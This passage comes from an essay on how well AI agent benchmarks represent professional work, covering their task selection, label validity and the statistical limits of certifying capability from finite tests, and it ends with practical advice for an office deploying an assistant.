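The researchers then excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client, can't be judged immediately, or can't be displayed in a web browser. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. Only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories remained.

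The researchers describe the result as highly representative of remote knowledge work. It is representative in length, since the average completion time matches that of 275 jobs sampled from Upwork, but the evidence on the types of work is much weaker. The researchers estimated what Upwork contains by classifying its category names, which gives a category with ten jobs as much weight as one with ten thousand. They acknowledge that the actual jobs lean more towards software.

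In the survey behind JobBench, more than 1,500 workers rated their duties from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted to hand them to AI. Li and colleagues kept occupations with an average rating above 3 and ranked them by total wages, so economic value still influenced which occupations they chose. The ratings show which work people dislike or find tedious, but not how often they do it.

A later filter creates a more serious bias. Several agents attempted each candidate task, and the team kept the task only if more than 90% of its rubrics were each passed by at least one run. This removes many faulty rubrics, but it also removes work that no current agent can do, so JobBench can't show how common such work is.

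JobBench also shows that task sets covering the same occupations can differ in difficulty. Its easy set covers the same occupations as the main set but has fewer conflicting files and requires no web searches. Agents scored 26 to 31 points higher on the easy set.

**Observed use.** Somerstep and colleagues started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT. They removed duplicates and conversations in languages other than English, which left 1.67 million. A model classified 789,768 of these as work-related, and the team matched 668,380 of those to at least one O\*NET task.

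This is the only source of the five that gives large-scale frequencies, but it records what people thought a chatbot could help with. If lawyers don't trust a chatbot with contracts, contract work will look rarer than it is. The results also depend on where the conversations come from. Somerstep's team found that 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in Anthropic's study of its own users, though the two studies used different thresholds for counting a task.

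The team's test of capability is less convincing than its record of use. Kimi K2.5 wrote the scenarios, acted as the agent, and simulated the tools and the user, so an error about how accountants work could affect the task and the attempt in the same way. The scenarios also include only work for which the researchers could find suitable tools.

Niu and colleagues reconstructed agent sessions by restoring the conversation and files as they stood just before a user's request and removing everything the original agent did afterwards. This preserves difficulties that task writers seldom invent. They also made some software unavailable, introduced network failures and added irrelevant files. The heaviest level of clutter lowered the scores of four agents running Claude Opus 4.8 by 9 to 20 points.

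The fifth agent, DuMate, lost less than two points and came first with all four models tested, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. It may be the best agent, or it may have benefited because the tasks came from its own users. Those users had presumably learned which tasks it handles well, and its developers may have improved it on similar requests. A fairer comparison would also use sessions from the other agents' platforms.

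Niu's team discarded sessions that had only one turn or made little use of tools and files, so the benchmark's tasks are probably harder than what DuMate's users typically ask for.

### Near parity or near zero?

In autumn 2025, these choices led to opposite conclusions about AI and professional work. GDPval suggested that models were close to matching experts, with win rates above 50% in some occupations. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed six of 240 projects. A manager who read only one of these results might have planned to automate whole jobs or ignored agents altogether, depending on which one it was.

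Much of the difference comes from the kinds of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering writing, web search and administrative tasks that many professions share. The projects in their own benchmark include animation, architecture, product design and games. The few projects that agents completed were mostly in audio, images, report writing and web data, and some of these resemble GDPval's tasks.

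Leaving out writing also lowered the score on the Remote Labor Index. Suppose writing made up 20% of freelance work and clients would accept half of what agents wrote. Including writing in that proportion would raise the success rate from 2.5% to 12% (0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 50%). This is still low, but it is almost five times the published figure for the same agents.

Project length also matters. The median Remote Labor Index project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 hours, more than twice the mean in GDPval. Longer projects give an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins all of the work. They also often require several consistent files, such as different views of the same house. About 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files.

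Both benchmarks compare the agent's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success, so a stricter pass mark probably isn't the main cause. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also judged whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and they could fail a project for one critical flaw.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Better evidence comes from a separate check, in which two of the researchers reviewed submissions from 50 projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. Wrongful rejections could still affect up to 5.8% of projects (the one-sided 95% confidence limit), which would put the best agent's true success rate at about 8% at most.

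Somerstep and colleagues say the results disagree partly because both teams created custom tasks. That explanation doesn't fit the Remote Labor Index well, since clients had paid for most of its projects. Both results can be right about their own tasks, but neither gives the share of professional work that AI can do. That share depends on how common each kind of task is, which neither team measured.

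### Does a benchmark measure what its name suggests?

Employers who can't inspect every task often rely on a benchmark's label, such as "reasoning" or "safety". Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested such labels by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They adapted two ideas that social scientists use to check whether a test measures what it is meant to.

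*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same thing give similar results. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly. *Discriminant validity* means that tests of different things give less similar results. If a reasoning benchmark's rankings match those of knowledge benchmarks as closely as those of other reasoning benchmarks, the scores give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities.

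Desai and colleagues gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label. They then calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks and compared same-label pairs with different-label pairs. For each pair, they also checked whether two separate ability estimates predicted models' answers better than one shared estimate.

Many of the safety benchmarks failed the first test, because rankings on benchmarks with the same safety label often correlated only weakly. Perhaps their builders defined the label differently. The capability benchmarks overlapped too much, with rankings often correlating as strongly between labels as within them. The same overlap is why scores on a few visual puzzles can predict coding scores. Rankings sometimes correlated more strongly between benchmarks with a similar format, such as multiple choice, than between benchmarks with the same label.

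BBQ-accuracy is the clearest case of a misleading name. It is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings correlate more strongly with those on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, it is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for new commercial models, so a company checking a model for bias may be looking mainly at how well the model reasons.

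The study excluded longer tasks, so these results apply only to benchmarks where each task is a single question and answer. The labels are also broad, so two benchmarks could disagree because each measures a different but legitimate part of safety. A weak correlation doesn't prove that one of the benchmarks is invalid, but it is a reason to read the tasks.

Strong agreement between two benchmarks' rankings also doesn't show that they match real work, since two batteries made up entirely of short indemnification clauses would probably rank agents in nearly the same order.

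## Why is there no principled design method for open-ended domains?

There is no known procedure for designing a finite battery for an open-ended domain with a guarantee about how an agent will do on tasks outside the battery. Such a guarantee would state a margin of error and a confidence level, such as "within 10 points of the true success rate, with 95% confidence". A domain is open-ended when nobody can list the kinds of task it contains or the factors that make them hard. Someone could come close to listing these for meeting scheduling, but not for the work of a general assistant in a small office. The assistant might translate a supplier's letter, dispute a water bill and plan a retirement party in the same week.

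No principled design method is possible without assumptions. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that, whatever the test results, another model could give the same answers on the tested tasks and entirely different ones elsewhere. The assumptions must be strong enough to rule out such models and still be believable for work like the assistant's.

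### What random sampling guarantees

Statisticians have a guarantee that works for a task space of any size. Suppose a tester draws *n* tasks independently from a fixed distribution and gives each result a score between 0 and 1. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a large error in the average:

P(|average score − true average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*), which is 9.6 points for 200 tasks and 4.3 points for 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality is looser than the earlier formula for clean runs, giving a lower bound of about 91% instead of 98.5% after 200 straight passes. But it also covers mixed results and partial credit, and it assumes nothing about how the agent works. *Cer-Eval* (2025) proves that if a tester assumes only that scores are bounded, no procedure can reach a small margin with substantially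 fewer tasks. If a wider margin is acceptable, a tester who checks the results as they arrive can often stop early.

The variety of the assistant's work therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee, but the guarantee, like the bound for clean runs, covers only the distribution from which the tester draws. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that real tasks don't come from standard test sets. Two hundred random tasks from GDPval, for example, would support a guarantee only about GDPval.

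*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows how non-random sampling can bias an evaluation. The researchers used chatbot conversations in which users had rated every response. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. If users reject a fifth of all responses, for example, rejected responses will make up about a third of such a sample. In the experiment, the bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

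Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to base evaluation on *generality*, which they define as average performance over a distribution Q of tasks. In their theorems, a "task" is a kind of work with *m* test items, and the tester draws *n* such kinds independently from Q. They conclude that using *n* kinds instead of one reduces the error by a factor of √*n*. That is right, but they also state that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*), which doesn't follow from their own proof. The correct standard error is

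√(σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nm*))

where σ_b measures how much success rates vary between kinds of work and σ_w how much results vary within one. Suppose a tester uses ten kinds with 1,000 items each, and success rates vary between kinds with a standard deviation of 20 points. The rate in the paper would treat these as 10,000 independent tasks, with a standard error of half a point at most. The true standard error is about 6 points, and more items of the same ten kinds won't reduce it.

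Even the correct formula depends on Q. Dhar and colleagues say that their approach requires only a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of evaluation, but for the office assistant, obtaining that sample is the whole difficulty. They also recommend looking at success by level of difficulty, because two agents with the same average may fail on different tasks. This is good advice, but the success rate at each level is still an average over whatever tasks Q contains at that level.

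### Why the distribution is missing

There is no complete list of office tasks, and no agreed way to weight them or measure how similar they are. The work also changes once an agent is doing it. Some of these problems are easier to solve than they look.

There is no list of everything people might ask an assistant to do, so benchmark builders cannot sample tasks the way a pollster samples names from an electoral register. They often reuse existing material instead. Among the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that took their tasks from a single source, that source was most often another benchmark.

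A random sample of requests can partly make up for the missing list. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If *n* random requests include *k* kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next request will be of a new kind is about *k*/*n*. If 24 kinds appear once in 400 requests, the chance is about 6%. The office could therefore estimate how much of its work the sample has missed without knowing what that work is. But the estimate depends on what counts as a kind. If the tester treats every request as its own kind, *k* equals *n* and the estimate is 100%.

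Weights are partly a matter of preference. The office could weight tasks by how often they occur, how long they take people or how serious a mistake would be. The choice matters because in the scheduling example one stratum made up 5% of requests but 91% of the expected loss. Users also have different mixes of tasks, which lists of occupations don't show. The agent that was 59% reliable on the law firm's clauses would be 83% reliable on the planner's. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) proves that for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average over all possible weightings equals the score on the worst task. For this agent that is 20%, its success rate on scattered clauses, and for a general assistant it would usually be close to zero. One employer can avoid the problem by choosing its own weights, but a public registry can't if it gives every caller the same score.

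A battery can support a claim about an untested task only if it contains similar tasks, and similarity depends on which features count. An indemnity clause in Polish resembles an English indemnity clause in subject and a Polish letter of complaint in language. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe showed that logic alone can't determine which tasks are more alike. If a property is defined as the group of tasks that have it, four tasks have 16 possible properties, counting the empty group, and any two of the tasks share exactly four of them. With *N* tasks, every pair shares 2^(*N*−2) properties, so if all properties count equally, all pairs of tasks are equally similar.

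Testers therefore have to choose which properties matter. TASTE makes this choice by setting weights for different changes of tool, and ACE makes it by relying on similar descriptions. Majumdar defines a distance between workloads that depends on the distance between their tasks, but leaves the distance between tasks for others to specify.

Test designers could instead count two tasks as similar if the same agents pass both. This is a sensible way to check strata after a test, but it can't classify a task that no agent has tried, and the groups may change with the next agent. Results from an agent with weak Polish will group the three texts differently from results from an agent that doesn't understand indemnities.

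The work also changes. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) recommends that a benchmark built to match real use name the users, the product, the sessions that count and the dates, because the mix of tasks drifts as products and models change. Nursing changes too, so NCSBN repeats its practice analysis. With agents, however, good results cause some of the drift. If the assistant passes the battery and handles short letters well, staff will start sending it long contracts, and the battery will no longer match its work.

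These problems interact. If an employer has a record of past requests, a random sample from it supplies both a list of tasks and their frequencies. If the work stayed the same, Hoeffding's inequality would apply and the tester would never have to decide which tasks are alike. But the work changes, so the tester has to judge whether new requests resemble old ones, and there is no agreed measure for that. "Office work" as a whole is harder still, because nobody has a record of it.

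### Guarantees for several workloads

A tester who doesn't know the exact mix may still know several that are possible. Wu and colleagues calculate how many test tasks it takes to estimate an agent's success in *m* known workloads at once. If the workloads have no tasks in common, the number grows in proportion to *m*, so the tester might as well run *m* separate batteries. If they overlap, the tester can draw one sample from a blend *q* and, for each workload *p*, multiply the score on task *z* by *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*). The number of tasks needed is then at most proportional to

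(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

where δ is the acceptable chance of error and *V* measures how little the workloads overlap. To find 1 + *V*, the tester calculates Σ *p*(*z*)²/*q*(*z*) for each workload, takes the largest value, and chooses the blend that makes this value as small as possible.

The planner's clauses were 70% short, 20% mutual and 10% scattered, and the law firm's were 30%, 40% and 30%. An even blend of the two is 50%, 30% and 20%. If the clauses within each stratum are the same for both, the planner's sum is 0.49/0.5 + 0.04/0.3 + 0.01/0.2, or 1.16, and the law firm's is also 1.16. By this measure, one sample could serve both if it were about 16% larger than a sample for one of them, plus a little for making two estimates at once. For ten offices whose work had nothing in common, the sum would be 10.

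Wu and colleagues also prove that a tester who draws independently from one blend can't do much better, as long as the blend doesn't make any workload's tasks extremely rare. This comes close to a design method, since it identifies which blend to draw from. But Wu and colleagues assume the tester knows every possible workload in advance. They leave task families that are only partly specified, which include every open-ended domain, to future work.

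Their paper also uses a limit on how much an agent's average score can change when its work changes. The distance between two workloads is the largest difference between any group of tasks' share of one and its share of the other. If scores run from 0 to 1, the agent's average can't differ between the workloads by more than this distance. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 90% of 200 random requests, and the office is sure that its future work will be within a distance of 10% of its present work. Subtracting 9.6 points for sampling error and 10 for the change leaves a success rate of at least 70% on the future work. But the office can check its 10% figure only by looking at the new work when it arrives.

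Majumdar asks when a change in the task distribution would invalidate a claim of general competence. The paper defines artificial general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, their distribution, a performance measure and a limit on resources. It proves that an agent can qualify under one distribution and fail under another, because one can put all its weight on a task the agent does well and the other on a task it does badly. A second theorem assumes only that the agent fails at least one task in the set, and Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can then disqualify the agent.

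That conclusion is too strong, because the proof uses a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose an agent must succeed on 95% of its tasks. If it succeeds on all of them now, it will keep qualifying until it fails on more than 5%. If it already fails on 4%, a shift of about one percentage point can disqualify it.

Majumdar also argues that no program can always decide from an agent's code whether the agent qualifies. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. But the agents in the paper have limited resources. With a time limit and a finite set of tasks, a tester could in principle find out by running every task. So the result can't hold as generally as Majumdar states it, and it doesn't explain why batteries are hard to design.

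### Certifying a rule

An average leaves room for rare failures, but some claims don't. Someone who says that an agent can do addition usually means that it gets every sum right. Wu and colleagues show why testing from the outside can't establish this in general. Their model is a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, that takes *n* binary digits as input. A tester tries *T* inputs, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, and has to estimate the number of failing inputs to within *M*. If

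*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2^(*n*−2)

and the circuits may be larger than a fixed multiple of *n*, no tester can do this with a probability of two-thirds for every circuit.

The proof uses two circuits, one that never fails and one that fails on 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. Building in such a fault takes only two comparisons. The tests have at most a one-in-four chance of including any of the failing inputs, and if they include none, both circuits give the same test results.

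With 40 binary digits there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and 100,000 tests can't reliably distinguish a circuit with no failures from one with 2.7 million. That is only one failing input in 400,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out estimating an average. But the failing inputs could make up a much larger share of those the circuit handles in use. The run of failing inputs might contain every date after 2038 or, as the digit-length example suggests, numbers that are common on a company's invoices but rare in a uniform draw.

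Testing can guarantee something about the untested answers if they are linked to the tested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. A wrong parity function is wrong on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss the fault less than once in a thousand attempts.

Nobody has shown that language models have such a convenient structure. Wu and colleagues expect their negative result to extend to neural networks but don't prove it. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that such a structure can be fragile. If a tester allows for circuits or transformers (the networks behind language models) that are only slightly larger than necessary, the number of examples needed to certify exact behaviour can become exponentially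 large, even for functions that a few examples would otherwise certify.

### The argument that coding tasks are enough

*Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It measures the distance between two batteries as the largest difference between the scores they give any agent in a chosen class, and proves that for every battery there is another, built from mathematics and coding tasks, that is as close to it as anyone likes. The design problem would be solved if this meant that a good set of coding problems could stand in for the office assistant's work.

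The theorem has two mild assumptions. Nearly all of the agents' answers must fall within some finite set of strings, which is always true if answers have a maximum length. The overall score must also change smoothly as the results on individual tasks change.

The proof depends on an unusual coding task, which is to submit source code that exactly matches a given string. The checker awards 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Chojecki can reproduce any scoring rule on a finite set of answers by combining many of these checkers, each multiplied by a suitable number. Answers outside the set are so rare that they hardly affect the result.

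For the contract summariser, this method keeps every contract and the task of summarising it, and replaces only the lawyer's checker with a table of every likely summary and the score it deserves. Somebody would need the lawyer's checker to fill in the table. The table would also be enormous, since a 20-word sentence with two options for each word has more than a million versions.

The theorem therefore doesn't help anyone choose a finite set of probes. It starts from an existing battery, leaves the tasks unchanged, and puts no useful limit on the number of strings. Chojecki suggests that carefully designed coding benchmarks could in principle approximate much of real-world evaluation at lower cost. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent that can repair software can also summarise a contract. The evidence would have to come from studies like PACE, which measure whether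 results on one kind of task predict results on another.

Chojecki's comparison of coding with mathematics is more useful. A proof checker always gives the same result for the same proof, which removes one source of noise. But it rejects everything that isn't a proof, so it can't tell a good contract summary from a bad one. Chojecki shows that batteries made only of formal proofs can't approximate every scoring rule, however many such batteries a tester combines.

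### Brunswik, Cronbach and the museum of everything

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. In the 1940s, Egon Brunswik complained that experimenters carefully sampled people but not situations. They tested many subjects in one or two artificial settings and then drew conclusions about perception in general. Brunswik objected that varying one factor while holding the others constant separates features that occur together in life, much as a covering array separates large meetings from full calendars.

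Brunswik called his alternative *representative design*. To study how people judge size, he had a student interrupted at intervals during her daily life over several weeks and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. He had no list of situations to sample from, so he sampled moments instead. This gave him situations in roughly the proportions she encountered them, but only for one student in one place.

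*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, turned a related idea into a calculation. Older test theory treated measurement error as a single quantity. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the newer theory divides it among sources such as raters, test items and occasions. If several judges score several agents on the same tasks, the error variance in comparing the agents is

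σ²(agent × task)/*n*ₜ + σ²(agent × judge)/*n*ⱼ + σ²(rest)/(*n*ₜ*n*ⱼ)

where *n*ₜ is the number of tasks and *n*ⱼ the number of judges. The second term is large when some judges favour particular agents.

Suppose the standard deviations behind the first two terms are 40 points and 3 points. Ignoring the third term, the standard error with 400 tasks and one judge is 3.6 points. Increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 lowers it only to 3.0, while keeping 400 tasks and using three judges lowers it to 2.6. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this reasoning to benchmarks scored by language models, and points out that adding tasks doesn't reduce the second term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar point about choices that a tester fixes for a whole evaluation, such as the scoring method. Only a comparison across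 different designs can reduce the error from these choices.

In Cronbach's theory, the tester has to define the *universe*, which is the set of conditions they want to generalise to. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, treats three ways of prompting a model as a sample from a universe of common strategies. This is reasonable, but it remains an assumption because there is no list of strategies to draw from. If a tester did the same with the office assistant's tasks, the formula would give a precise margin of error for a universe that nobody had described.

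Raji, Bender and colleagues brought the argument to AI in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything, but whose rooms have rather arbitrary themes and whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers had come to treat benchmarks such as ImageNet (labelled photographs) and GLUE (language tasks) as measures of general ability, although each was a limited collection that reflected its builders' choices. They recommend using benchmarks with narrower, clearly stated purposes, along with other ways of examining a system.

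The best evidence against this critique is the correlation Zeng and Papailiopoulos found between scores on very different benchmarks. If ability has only a few dimensions, a limited collection of tests might measure it well enough. But that correlation comes from existing benchmarks, so it can't reflect work that no benchmark covers.

### Working without a method

The office can narrow its claim until the task space is small enough to describe. It might limit the assistant to translating letters, disputing bills and booking travel, and write a blueprint for each task. It can then use every method that works for scheduling, but it gives up much of the variety that made a general assistant attractive. It also has to keep other requests away from the agent, including those that almost fit, such as a letter with a contract attached.

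If the office wants to keep the variety, it can sample the work as it happens, as Brunswik did. If someone picks five requests at random each week and checks the assistant's results in full, the office has 200 checked results after 40 weeks. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws, but they don't all have to come from the same distribution. The margin of 9.6 points therefore applies to the average of the 40 weekly success rates even if the work changed every week, but it doesn't apply to week 41. These checks also find mistakes only after the assistant has made them, so at first a person should approve results before they leave the office.

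Records of live work can also improve a battery. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* recommends resampling complete sessions to see whether the estimated mix of tasks is stable. If it isn't, the tester should collect more sessions or use broader categories. The tester should then compare this mix with the benchmark's and add tasks of every common kind that the benchmark lacks, provided that a checker can still verify the results. Work that is hard to check will therefore stay underrepresented, even in a regularly updated benchmark.

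The remaining gaps do less harm if users know about them. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone who certifies a capability state what they assumed about the task family. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* similarly includes a table that lists which test tasks were eligible, how many the researchers drew, how they drew them and what they left out. For example, the 30 tasks from BFCL came from 550 simple single-turn items, and the researchers excluded multi-turn ones.

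*EnvOS* (2026) tests whether computer-using agents notice when information changes during a task. Its supplementary environments must pass 389 automated tests. A reference agent must solve both the original and the changed version of a task, while a deliberately deficient agent must solve the original but fail the changed version. The paper still calls these checks a "bounded certifier" and says they don't prove that an evaluation is sound.

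The office's own statement could be short: "The assistant succeeded on 180 of 200 requests drawn at random from those staff sent between March and May 2026. None involved phone calls, and we excluded payments over $500." A manager who wants the assistant to pay a $2,000 invoice can then see that the test didn't cover payments that large.
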